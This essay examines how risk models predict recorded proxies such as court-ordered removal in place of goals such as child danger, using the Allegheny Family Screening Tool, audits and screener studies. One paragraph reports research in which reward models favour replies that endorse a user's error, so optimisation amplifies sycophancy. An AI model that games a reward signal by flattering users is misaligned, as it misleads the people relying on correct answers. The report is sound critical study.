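# Proxy Targets in High-Stakes Prediction and the Goals They Stand In For

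## What a model predicts and what its users want

Child protection agencies, hospitals and courts use risk models to estimate from a person's records how likely some event is. Developers fit these models to past cases with recorded outcomes, so the event has to be one that gets recorded. But the people who read the estimates often care about something that is recorded incompletely or not at all.

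In an invented example, a teacher calls a child abuse hotline in Colorado about a six-year-old boy who has come to school with a bruised arm for the second time in a month. He told her that his mother's boyfriend gets angry at night. The mother says the boyfriend has moved out. A team of screeners usually reviews such a report the next day. They can screen it in, which sends it to an investigator, or screen it out, which closes it without an investigation. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) observed screeners in one Colorado county and found that a team spends five to ten minutes on a case. The team spends much of that time weighing signs of likely abuse, such as an adult's criminal record, against signs of safety, such as a trusted adult in the child's life.

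The team wants to know whether the boy is in danger. The model the county is introducing instead gives them a score from 1 to 20 for how likely the authorities are to remove him from his home within two years. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a similar tool since 2016. Danger and removal are related, but a child in danger may stay at home because a grandparent moves in or because nobody investigates.

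The *goal*, written Y\*, is the outcome that decision makers care about. The *proxy target*, or *proxy*, written Y, is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict in its place. A *mismatch* is any systematic difference between the two, also called target variable bias, construct gap or label choice bias. The definition covers only systematic differences because random errors that cancel out over many cases do much less harm than errors in the same direction.

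A model cannot always be trained on the goal itself. Some goals are impossible to measure even in principle. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that nobody has a list of all the crimes people actually committed. Other goals, such as a detailed assessment of every patient's health needs, are measurable in principle but difficult to measure in practice. Danger to a child is hard to measure for both reasons. Abuse mostly happens out of sight, and agencies investigate only the referrals they screen in. In 2018, American agencies received 4.3 million referrals and screened in 56 percent of them, according to figures that Zytek and colleagues cite. The other 1.9 million or so were not investigated, so there is no finding either way. Agencies could collect more data, but Liu and colleagues warn that extra surveillance of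 the people concerned raises serious problems of privacy and consent.

### Where the idea comes from

People worried about this kind of substitution long before anyone automated it. *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, a 1975 essay by the management scholar Steven Kerr, describes the problem in organizations. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but reward them for publishing. Kerr partly blamed a fascination with "objective" criteria, which leads managers to look for something simple they can count and then treat it as the whole job. A developer who picks a column of an administrative database to train on is making much the same kind of choice.

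In the same year the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Kerr and Goodhart were both describing how professors and banks change what they do when somebody starts to use a number to reward or control them.

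A model that only predicts a proxy does not by itself widen the gap between the proxy and the goal. A removal score does not remove anyone, and the gap between removal and danger in its training data comes from past practice. Training a system to *raise* the proxy can widen the gap. Developers do this with chatbots when they fit a reward model to human ratings of answers, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The developers want correct answers, but the reward model predicts approval, and people tend to approve of agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tested public reward models on questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer. For each question, the researchers generated 64 replies that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent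 of the questions. The researchers then drew a number of fresh replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. On the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, drawing more replies made the chosen one more likely to endorse the user's mistake, so the proxy went up while the goal went down. On the other questions, drawing more replies made the chosen one less likely to endorse the mistake.

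*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives an early statement of the problem for models that only predict. It argues that people need an explanation of a model's output when the formal problem leaves out part of the real one, and it lists five such situations. One is "mismatched objectives", where the algorithm optimizes a proxy for the ultimate goal. The paper's example is a clinical system that aims at cholesterol control and ignores whether patients are likely to stick to the treatment. The other four are scientific understanding, because nobody can fully state what knowledge is; safety, because nobody can test a complex system against every scenario; ethics, because a notion like fairness may be too abstract to encode; and trade-offs between competing aims.

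Doshi-Velez and Kim separate this kind of incompleteness from uncertainty. Statisticians can quantify the errors that come from a small data set, but an incomplete objective produces a bias that nobody has quantified, so a confidence interval around a removal score doesn't reflect it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had made nearly the same point a year earlier, tracing the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between performance on test data and the consequences of real use. It is less clear how much explanations help with such a mismatch. A list of the factors behind a score lets a screener see that earlier referrals raised it, but the screener has to know from elsewhere whether earlier referrals are associated with danger or only with removal.

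### How proxy and goal come apart

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, trace mismatch back to the way the data came about. They draw a causal diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. It has five kinds of variable:

- X, the records that the model can use
- Z, what only the human decision maker knows, for instance something a caller mentioned on the phone
- D, the decision
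- Y\*, the goal
- Y, the proxy

Arrows run from X and Z to the decision because people use both to decide. Arrows also run from the decision to the goal and the proxy. For example, enrolling a patient in a treatment program can both improve the patient's health and raise their medical costs. The link between Y\* and Y represents how well the record captures the goal.

Measurement error can cause a mismatch between a proxy and the goal it stands in for in any prediction task, but four more sources of mismatch arise when decisions affect outcomes. When an analyst estimates forest cover from a satellite photograph, no later decision can change the forest in the photograph, so measurement error is the only possible source. High-stakes predictions nearly always involve decisions that affect outcomes, because people make these predictions in order to act on them.

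*Measurement error* means that the proxy records the goal wrongly or only in part. Suppose a company that wants to hire people who do good work trains a model on managers' reviews of past staff. Those reviews also reflect how well each person got along with the manager. Such errors often affect some groups more than others. If managers underrate one group of employees, the model learns to underrate applicants from that group, whereas errors spread evenly across everyone would mostly make the ranking less precise. A hospital algorithm that predicted medical spending instead of medical need similarly underestimated the needs of one group of patients.

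*Intervention effects* occur when past decisions change the outcomes in the records. For example, a school may want to find the pupils who will fail without a tutor. In earlier years, teachers found tutors for many of these pupils, and a good number passed. A model trained on those results learns to predict that similar pupils will pass, so a school that followed it would assign its tutors to other pupils.

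*Selective labels* are a familiar problem for banks. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from, and selective labels exist only for people who received a certain decision. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Its model therefore learns only from borrowers, even though it has to score everyone who applies.

How much selective labels harm the model depends on how the bank chose its borrowers. If it had approved loans at random, the borrowers would still resemble the applicants. *Selection bias* arises because the bank chose selectively instead. Suppose its loan officers turned down most self-employed people for years. The files then hold thousands of salaried borrowers and a handful of self-employed ones, probably the most creditworthy of them, and the model will predict less accurately for the next self-employed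 applicant. Guerdan and colleagues consider selective labels most troublesome when combined with selection bias.

*Confounding* occurs when something outside the records influenced both the decision and the outcome. For example, a doctor sees two patients with the same recorded age and blood pressure. One looks gray and unsteady, so the doctor sends that patient to the hospital and the other one home. The hospital patient fares worse. Because nobody recorded how the patients looked, hospital care appears to go with worse outcomes among otherwise identical people. If the doctor had acted only on recorded facts, a statistician could undo much of this distortion by comparing like with like, but the usual methods of causal inference cannot fully correct for confounding. People often defend keeping a human in the loop because the human knows things the model does not. That knowledge is simply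 an advantage when decisions don't affect outcomes, but when they do, it has also shaped the data the model learned from.

Guerdan and colleagues discuss *omitted payoffs* as a related problem, separate from the five sources. An omitted payoff is something the decision maker values that the predicted outcome leaves out. A house buyer with a perfect forecast of the resale price still cares about road noise. In hotline screening, investigating a family in which no abuse took place can cause parents and children lasting distress, which a forecast of removal, however accurate, does not include. Better records of removals would not help, because removal is only one of the outcomes that matter.

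Several of these sources can affect one label. Foster care placement, for example, is observed only for children whose cases were screened in. The screener may have based that decision on something the caller said, and the family may then have received help that made placement unnecessary.

### Why a good test result does not settle the matter

A hypothetical county receives reports about 1,000 children, 120 of whom are in danger. Over the next two years, it removes 50 children from their homes, including 40 of the 120.

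A model that predicted removal perfectly would flag 50 children in the county, 40 of them in danger. But the screeners are looking for all 120 children in danger, and the model would miss 80 of them.

The developers could not have noticed this problem by measuring the model's accuracy on the proxy. They test a model on held-out data, meaning past cases that they kept out of training, and compare its predictions with the recorded outcomes. The county's file has a column for removal but none for danger. Suppose a second county had an identical file, with 1,000 children and 50 removals, but those 50 were the only children in danger. The model would find all of them, yet every figure that developers could compute from the file would be the same as in the first county.

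Guerdan and colleagues make the same point by dividing the work into two steps. A *measurement model* states how the goal relates to the available data, and a *prediction model* then learns to forecast the measurement model's output. A developer who trains directly on removals has already adopted the simplest measurement model, in which danger equals removal. Held-out data test only the prediction step, so testing that assumption requires other evidence, such as a comparison with additional outcomes. Researchers skip the measurement step too. Of the 72 experiments Guerdan and colleagues reviewed on how people decide with a model's help, 66 treated the proxy and the goal as the same thing. These 66 also assumed that the person and the model saw the same information and that decisions had no effect on outcomes. Their findings about how well people use predictions may therefore not carry over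 to real deployments, where proxy and goal often differ.

A common way to report a test result is the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". In this case, it is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen child whom the county removed a higher score than a randomly chosen child whom it did not, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every removed child ranks above every other child. The AUC measures only ranking, and only for a particular outcome, which readers can easily overlook when a brochure gives the number alone.

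In the invented county the perfect removal model has an AUC of 1 for removal. For danger the calculation goes as follows. One third of the children in danger carry a flag, and so do 10 of the 880 children who are not in danger. Draw one child from each group. The child in danger ranks higher about 33 percent of the time, the two children tie about 66 percent of the time, and counting the ties as half gives an AUC of 0.66. Compare a second imaginary model that flags exactly the 120 children in danger:

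| Model | Children flagged | Children in danger found | AUC for removal | AUC for danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor of removal | 50 | 40 of 120 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Perfect detector of danger | 120 | 120 of 120 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The county can use its records to compute the AUC for removal but not for danger. A developer who chose between the two models by their AUC for removal would keep the one that predicts removal, which misses the 80 children.

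## Removal from home as a stand-in for child safety

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, had an unusual amount of data about its residents long before it had a screening tool. Its Department of Human Services links records from child protection, mental health and drug treatment, the county jail, juvenile probation and public benefits. Hotline screeners could look up everyone named in a report, but they had no consistent way to weigh what they found, so a father's time in jail might decide one case and be overlooked in another. In 2014 the county invited proposals to make better use of the records, and it chose a team led by the health economist Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, with Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California. Their model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, went into use in August 2016.

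The tool can influence decisions on only some of the calls. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse or severe neglect, as 17 percent of the county's reports did in 2015. Screeners have discretion over the rest, known as general protective services reports. They screened out 52 percent of these between April 2010 and May 2016, according to the developers' account of the tool's first version, *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017).

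### What the developers could have predicted

The developers acknowledged that they could not predict what they wanted to. They distinguished *latent risk*, the chance that a child will come to harm if nobody acts on the report, from *observed risk*, which is what appears in the records after the county has acted. To learn latent risk, they would have needed two years of data on reported children whom the county had left alone. Researchers who predict hospital readmission often have similar data, because they can study patients who received no services after discharge. No child protection agency does. In Allegheny County, screeners had sent about half of the children on for investigation, and what happened to them next depended partly on the investigators. Vaithianathan and colleagues warned that the risk factors in the records would therefore mix the factors behind harm with those behind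 past screening decisions.

They also decided to predict events over two years and leave the immediate crisis to the screeners, who already concentrate on the allegation. The first version did not use the allegation. For the boy with the bruised arm, it would have summarized his family's history, and the team would still have had to judge whether he was safe that night.

The developers couldn't use the obvious target, substantiated maltreatment, which is an official finding that abuse or neglect took place. Most of the data came from general protective services reports, for which "substantiated" did not have a very meaningful definition.

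Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment are much less ambiguous, and they were the county leadership's greatest priority, but there were too few to train a model on. The developers looked for children who had been the subject of a call between April 2010 and February 2015 and who suffered such an event more than 50 days later, a gap meant to ensure that the event was a new incident. They found 21 children, and screeners had screened out 10 of them.

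That left a new report about the same child (*re-referral*) and placement in foster care as the two outcomes common enough to model. Re-referral seemed a reasonable test of a decision to screen out, because if nobody calls again, perhaps the family did not need an investigation. Placement was supposed to test a decision to screen in, but the developers noticed that the logic here is weaker. If investigations protect children, screening a child in should make foster care *less* likely. A high placement rate among screened-in children is a good sign only if many of the placements would have happened anyway. The developers did not show this, but they used placement because they reasoned that families heading for one are likely to have more risk and need.

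### From two models to one

The first version of the tool contained two models. One was trained only on children who had been screened in, and estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if screened in. The other was trained only on children who had been screened out, and estimated the chance of re-referral if screened out. Training each model on only one screening outcome stops it from simply learning whom screeners used to pick.

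The developers had 76,964 records, one for each child in each report, from April 2010 to April 2014. They started with more than 800 variables and kept 71 for the placement model and 59 for the re-referral model. On held-out data, the placement model had an AUC of about 0.76. They left race out because including it barely improved accuracy, though they noted that other variables, such as criminal history, correlate with race.

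The figure of 0.76 is flawed even as a measure of how well the model predicts placement. It describes only children whom the county had screened in, while the tool scores children in every report. Nobody can compute how well the model would have ranked the screened-out children had the county investigated them, which is the problem of selective labels again. The figure was also too high, because the developers had split some siblings between the training and test data, so some families appeared in both. In its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services corrected the AUC at rollout to 0.70.

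To produce a score, the tool ranked the model's estimates and divided the ranking into twenty equal groups. A score of 20 means that a child is in the top 5 percent, and fewer than half of the children with that score are removed. The screener saw one number for the whole report, the highest score that any child received from either the placement model or the re-referral model. If an older child scored 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and a younger one scored 7 and 11, the screener saw 15. The same number could therefore be a forecast of either foster care or another phone call, depending on the report.

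Only the placement score could trigger a *mandatory screen-in*, which required an investigation unless a supervisor overrode it. The county set the threshold to capture as many deaths and near-deaths as possible. About a quarter of reports scored above it, and they included 60 of the 123 deaths and near-deaths (49 percent), about twice what a random quarter would have captured. The placement score therefore carries some information about extreme harm. But the 123 cases include children whose injury came before the report or prompted it. Only 18 of the reports came more than 50 days before the death or near-death, early enough that an investigation might conceivably have prevented it. Half of those 18 scored 15 or higher.

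In December 2018 the county switched to a second version, which dropped the re-referral model. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons. Re-referral was less closely tied to serious abuse and neglect than placement was, and a high score could mean that separated parents kept reporting each other in a custody dispute. Screening staff often did not think the high-scoring calls needed an investigation. Calls to the hotline were also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model of future calls overrepresented Black children. When the developers compared the scores with hospital records, the re-referral score added nothing to the placement score.

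The developers also removed public benefits data and most of the mental health variables because the source systems had changed their formats and categories. They added birth records and, for the first time, the allegation. The new placement model used 126 variables. Its AUC was again about 0.76, this time with siblings kept together, and was higher for non-Black children (0.77) than for Black children (0.74).

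The mandatory screen-in became a *high-risk protocol*. If any child in a report scores above 17 and at least one child is young enough, the software defaults to an investigation, and a supervisor who disagrees has to write down why. The protocol covered 24 percent of reports. A *low-risk protocol* recommends screening a report out and at first covered 4 percent of reports. The county later loosened the low-risk criteria. A third version of the model was in use by 2023.

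### Removal is partly the agency's own act

Within two years of a report, 13 percent of the children the county had screened in spent time in foster care, compared with 5 percent of those it had screened out. But 53 percent of the screened-out children were reported again, compared with 45 percent of the screened-in children. The screeners were therefore investigating the children at greater risk if risk is measured by placements, but were slightly more likely to leave those children out if it is measured by new reports.

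The difference in placements has two obvious explanations, and both are probably true to some extent. The screeners may have recognized the more dangerous homes. Or an investigation may itself lead to placement, because a caseworker who visits a home sees things that nobody would otherwise have recorded. If two children are in equal danger and the county investigates only one of them, that child is more likely to enter foster care and so to appear, in a record of placements, to be the one who was in danger. We cannot determine from the figures of 13 and 5 percent how much each explanation contributes to the difference.

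The most common objection to the tool is therefore that it predicts what the child protection system will do, not what will happen to the child. The county raised this objection in its own FAQ: "Doesn't the AFST just predict child welfare system decision-making?" The department answered that placement is "reasonably independent" of the county's child welfare system because a judge decides on it and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers. It added that re-referral is independent because reports come from the community.

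A judge can prevent some unwarranted removals, but only in cases that reach the court. Which cases get there depends on reports, screeners and investigators, so court review can't account for endangered children whom nobody investigated. The FAQ acknowledges that the county had already dropped re-referral as a target by the time it published this answer. That left only placement, which depends more than re-referral does on the county's own decisions.

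The developers, Vaithianathan and colleagues, conceded more than the county did. They wrote in 2019 that, because true rates of maltreatment are so hard to determine, there are "valid concerns" that a model trained on placements may predict how institutions respond instead of underlying risk.

The FAQ also claims that the new model is "better than digital mammography in asymptomatic women". The comparison is misleading because mammography studies measure how well the test detects cancer, which is what a woman's doctor wants to know, while the tool's AUC measures how well it predicts court-ordered placement. A fair comparison would need either an AUC for predicting danger to children, which nobody has, or an AUC for predicting surgery from a mammogram.

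### The hospital check

The developers took the objection seriously enough to look for evidence outside the child protection system. With two doctors from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, they had a third party match children in the county's reports to the hospital's records. Of the 64,371 children, about a quarter had come to the emergency department or stayed in the hospital between 2002 and 2015. Vaithianathan and colleagues then compared children whose highest placement score was 20 with children whose highest score was 1:

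| Reason for hospital visit | Children scoring 20 | Children scoring 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-inflicted injury (ages 7 to 17) | 0.65% | 0.03% | about 21 |
| Physical assault | 3.14% | 0.18% | about 17 |
| Accidental fall | 5.25% | 3.79% | 1.4 |

In the table, hospital visits for falls hardly rose with children's scores, while visits for assaults rose much more steeply. If high-scoring children simply went to the hospital more often for everything, both should have risen about as steeply.

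The analysis used the highest score each child ever received and counted injuries from any point in the period, so the large ratios are not forecasts. An assault in 2009 might have put a child in the hospital and led to reports, an investigation and eventually a score of 20. A child with five reports also has five chances to get a high score. But the county's FAQ describes a child who scores 20 "at referral" as 21 times more likely to be hospitalized for a self-inflicted injury, which suggests that the score came first.

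The same 2017 report has a less dramatic result based on scores from before the injury. For children who had been reported in the two years before a hospital visit, the developers took the highest score from that period. It averaged 15.0 before an assault, 14.5 before a self-inflicted injury and 12.0 before an accidental fall. The remaining gap between assaults and falls is about three points on a scale of twenty.

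The developers repeated the check for the second version, again including analyses that counted only injuries after the report. They compared children in the high-risk group with all the others, which is a much less extreme contrast than 20 against 1. An odds ratio of 1 in the table below means that the high-risk group was no more likely to have the hospital visit, and higher numbers mean a stronger association:

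| Hospital visit after the report | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Cancer served as a placebo test. Danger at home does not give a child cancer, so a score that measures danger should not be associated with it. The association was not statistically significant for all children together, but it was for non-Black children (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), and their estimate was slightly higher than the one for abusive injury. Childhood cancer is rare, so this may well be chance. Or the score may partly pick out families who use this hospital more, or whose records are easier to match. Either way, the 2019 report by Vaithianathan and colleagues goes too far in concluding that the tool identifies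 children at risk of abuse-related injuries only.

In August 2020 the developers and a hospital colleague published a fuller version, *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, in *JAMA Pediatrics*. It covered 47,305 children and compared those with the top 5 percent of scores with those in the bottom half. During follow-up, 14.5 per 100 high-scoring children came to the hospital with an injury of any kind, compared with 4.9 per 100 low-scoring children. The rates were 2.0 and 0.2 per 100 for injuries linked to abuse, and 1.0 and 0.1 per 100 for suicide and self-harm. This time the study found no association with cancer.

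These results are good evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that the score reflects only an agency's habits, because children with high scores are hurt more often. But they don't show that placement is a good stand-in for danger, since a poor stand-in can pass the same test. In the invented county with 1,000 reported children, 40 of the 50 removed children (80 percent) are in danger, compared with 80 of the other 950 (about 8 percent). A model that predicted removal perfectly would therefore miss two thirds of the children in danger, even though the children it flagged would be nine or ten times as likely to be in danger as the rest, a ratio much like the one for abuse-related injuries in the 2020 study.

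Hospital injuries are also a proxy. About 98 of every 100 children in the top group had no recorded hospital visit for an abuse injury, and we don't know how many of them were safe. The tool mostly informs decisions about neglect, which can mean poor hygiene or inadequate housing and often leaves no injury for a hospital to record. Poverty could also produce some of the correlation, if poor children are both injured and removed more often. Finding out whether an investigation would have prevented any of the injuries needs a different kind of study.

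In the 2019 table, the score's association with injury was weaker for Black children. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, the developers' research center in Auckland, describes the tool as particularly sensitive to the risk facing White children and infers that the system may be protecting White children too little. The odds ratios could equally mean that the score is a worse measure of danger for Black children, as we would expect if their removals depended more on things other than danger.

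### Is a more accurate score a better one?

Before the launch, the county commissioned an ethical review from Tim Dare, a philosopher in Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, an academic at Berkeley. The county calls the review independent, although both reviewers belonged to the consortium that had won the contract. In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) argue that a model should always be compared with the alternatives. Screeners were already making these decisions, with errors and biases of their own. Dare and Gambrill see an ethical case for using a model if it makes fewer errors and people can see what those errors are.

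They also consider the worry about biased records. In criminal justice, they write, police stop young Black men more often, the stops lead to more recorded arrests, and a model trained on those arrests then recommends more stops. They think child protection is different because a high score leads to a visit, which can establish the family's actual level of risk and correct a mistaken score, and then to help.

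This point is fair when a family has nothing to hide and the caseworker recognizes it. It is less reassuring if the visit itself does harm, and the developers had acknowledged that investigations can be bad for families. It also doesn't help a child in danger who gets a low score, because the closer look never happens. Dare and Gambrill do insist that the tool's burdens are justified only if the help that follows is effective, and they treat this as something the county still had to ensure.

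A more basic problem is that "fewer errors" depends on what counts as an error. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with the reviewers and cited the tool's "demonstrated accuracy above current decisions". The developers had mainly demonstrated accuracy at predicting placement and re-referral. The same problem affects the county's report that screeners used to screen out one in four of the children whom the model would have screened in. Those decisions were mistakes if the score measures danger, but a screener may have been right to screen out a child after hearing something reassuring on the phone that was never in the database.

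The most detailed outside criticism came in 2023 with *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). The auditors obtained anonymized records from 2010 to 2014, the weights of several versions of the model, and three months of data from its use in 2021. They mostly analyzed an update of the second version that was in use in July 2021. They argue that seemingly technical design choices are policy decisions, and that nobody had debated them as such.

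One of these choices is to give each household a single score. The auditors imagine a report about a five-year-old who scores 5 and has siblings aged 10 and 15 who score 10 and 18. The alleged victim is the five-year-old, but the screener sees a high-risk label because of the teenager. The auditors found that individual children's scores were distributed similarly for Black and non-Black children, except at the very top and bottom. Under the household rule, 33 percent of Black households were labeled high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. Household size did not explain the difference. The developers had mostly tested whether each child's own score predicted that child's own removal, so they had not tested the number that screeners see.

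The auditors also examined which records raise a score. Someone in 27 percent of Black households had a history of juvenile probation, compared with 9 percent of other households. For county jail, the figures were 65 and 40 percent. Such a record can count against a family no matter how old it is or how minor the matter was. Yet when the auditors retrained the model without juvenile probation data, the AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, and it fell by the same amount when they left out every variable for whether a person had ever been in one of these systems. Removing the mental health data caused a similarly small loss, although a record of mental health treatment for the alleged perpetrator could raise a child's score by up to three points.

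So the county could have dropped the "ever" variables while losing almost none of the accuracy it was aiming for. Dropping them would have reduced the disparity only slightly. Among reports with five or more people, the tool recommended investigating 47 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without these variables, the gap was 15.6 points.

The audit's argument about disability shows most clearly why the choice of target matters. Early in 2023 the Associated Press reported that US Justice Department lawyers were looking into whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. The county replied that data on disabilities "is predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need more support (*Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny*, *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*, 2023). But the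 outcome is removal, so if caseworkers and courts are quicker to remove children from disabled parents, disability will predict removal whether or not the children are in more danger. A variable's predictive power can't settle whether it belongs in the model, because prejudice in past removals would also make it predictive.

The ACLU also objects that the tool helps decide who is investigated and so influences the removals against which it is later judged. This feedback loop can't have affected the original training data for the second version, because those outcomes ended on July 31, 2016, just before the tool went live. But the loop is a serious problem for anyone who retrains or evaluates the model on later years. The county limits it somewhat by hiding the score from the caseworkers who investigate, though the score still influences which families they visit.

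The auditors asked the county for comments in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication. The ACLU of Florida reports that the tool's designers did not respond either. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein have defended their work more generally as transparent. They told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC 17 News, that they publish the data fields and methods behind each tool. In April 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published a review of research on such models. The review discusses several critical studies but does not list the audit among its references. It argues that the tool has reduced racial disparities, a claim that depends on studies of what happened after the launch.

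### What the county says the score means

The 2024 review describes the tool as estimating how likely it is that a child faces "safety issues so significant" that a judge will order a removal within two years. This is nearly accurate, but it assumes that significant safety issues cause the removals. The training data record that a removal happened, but not whether a safety issue caused it or how significant that issue was. The department also wrote that it might replace the single score with several scores for different outcomes, which would at least make it harder to mistake any one of them for a measure of safety.

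By late October 2026, Allegheny County's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described the score more simply, as an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". The tool was still in use, but the page did not name the current version or mention removal as the target. The county may have changed the model since 2024. If it has not, it is telling the public that the tool predicts harm, when the tool actually predicts the proxy, court-ordered removal.

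## How child welfare workers read a removal score

In *Sibyl*, Zytek and colleagues split 19 Colorado screeners into three teams and gave each team seven to nine real referrals that their county had already handled, with the county's removal score added to the usual file. The teams discussed each case, made a decision and then explained how they had used the score.

Child welfare teams often did very little with the removal score. One team said they did not understand the score well enough to use it properly. When the researchers asked whether a score had made them reconsider, they said no, they were just surprised that it was so low. Another team did go back to a family's history to find out why the score was so high. The score was a forecast of removal over the next two years, and the teams could not see how to use it to decide whether to send an investigator now.

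Zytek and colleagues distinguish two problems that could cause this. A prediction target is *confusing* if its meaning or significance is unclear, and *unhelpful* if it is irrelevant to the decision. Better information about what a prediction implies can clear up confusion, but the only remedy they list for an unhelpful target is to retrain the model on a different one.

*Sibyl* concludes that the prediction target was confusing to screeners, not unhelpful, because the model "has been developed specifically to provide relevant information". That describes what the developers intended. The developers of the Allegheny tool also intended its re-referral score to be relevant, and they dropped it after a little over two years. Rhema Vaithianathan, one of *Sibyl*'s four authors, was introducing the model in the county at the time. The screeners' complaints fit either explanation, since people may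 not know how to use a number because nobody has explained it or because it has little use.

The researchers then built several pages of explanations and tested them with 13 screeners, who worked through 73 case analyses with artificial data. The screeners found a list of the factors behind the score helpful in 92 percent of the analyses. Another page showed what share of the children with a given score had been removed from home, and they found it helpful in only 21 percent. The list shows why a score is high, but not what a high score indicates. The most common reason the screeners gave for trusting the model was that the score agreed with their intuition.

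### Four ways to go wrong

Suppose the boy with the bruised arm gets a score of 17. The team could make at least four different mistakes:

- It could take the proxy for the goal and read the 17 as a measure of how much danger he is in.
- It could take a long-term forecast for present danger and conclude that he is not safe at home tonight.
- It could dismiss a useful score because the target seems wrong. Removal is not the same as danger, so the team ignores the number and never asks what in the family's history raised it.
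- It could let the proxy reshape what counts as a good decision. After a year with the tool, the team might think of good screening as finding the families that are heading for a removal, and give less thought to the harm an investigation can do.

A remedy for one of these mistakes can make another more likely. Reminding screeners that the score predicts removal, not danger, discourages them from mistaking the proxy for the goal, but it also gives them a reason to dismiss the score. And a screener who understands the difference might still come to judge decisions by whether the child was removed.

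### Screeners who knew what the score predicted

In July 2021, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and two other universities observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the Allegheny County hotline. This work led to two papers, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) and *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). Both papers report the same interviews, so neither independently confirms the other.

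The county had used the tool for almost five years by then, but most of the staff knew very little about how it worked. The county had deliberately told them little because it worried that they would enter data to get the score they wanted. To work it out for themselves, they guessed scores before running the tool, and sometimes ran it with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Some of their theories were only partly right. They thought that more people in a report meant a higher score, which is true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but additional children lower the score.

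The workers understood what the tool predicted much better. One screener said that the two-year risk of removal often did not feel "super relevant to the decision that is needed". The screeners wanted to know whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds and whether a parent was on drugs. Four screeners and one supervisor objected to using foster care placement as a stand-in for abuse or neglect. Two screeners said that children often enter foster care for other reasons, such as a teenager refusing to go home, though Cheng and colleagues did not check how common this is. Another screener noted that the agency's own involvement makes removal more likely, because "we're the only ones that can remove the children".

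The county's management saw the problem differently. In 2018 a deputy director said that screeners wanted to focus on the immediate allegation, and that getting them to trust the score was "a process". Some of the staff Kawakami and colleagues interviewed were open in principle to weighing the longer term as well, as the developers had intended, but did not know how. A screener might, for example, have to decide whether to send an investigator when a child seems safe today but has a high risk of removal within two years.

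All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said the score helped them when they were unsure. One screener used it to check for personal bias, for instance when a report described a dirty house and it was hard to tell whether the concern reflected a risk or a value judgment.

Zytek and colleagues were therefore too quick to rule out an unhelpful target. The screeners they studied worked in another state and used a different model, but that model had the same target, scale and lead developer. Some of the Allegheny staff understood the target and rejected it anyway, and more explanation would probably not have changed their minds. The staff could be wrong, because a family's long-term prospects may be a good reason to investigate even if nothing terrible is happening today. But somebody would have to make that case to them, which showing them a list of factors doesn't do.

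The staff adjusted for what they thought the score left out. In one case they overrode a high score that seemed to be due to a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another the score was low, but they screened the report in because the caller described worrying behavior by a visiting relative the tool had no data on. One child had a score of 20 but was already in custody, so the screener saw no use in an investigation.

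Such adjustments were common. By Cheng and colleagues' count, supervisors screened out 21 percent of the children whom the tool had marked for a mandatory screen-in between August 2016 and May 2018. The researchers also compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical rule that would investigate every child scoring 15 or higher. After the county sent them better data, they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022):

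| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Hypothetical rule | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The staff's decisions were much less racially disparate than the rule's would have been. But their rates with the tool were almost the same as before they had it, so the simplest explanation is that they mostly carried on as before. The totals do not show whether they investigated the same kinds of families.

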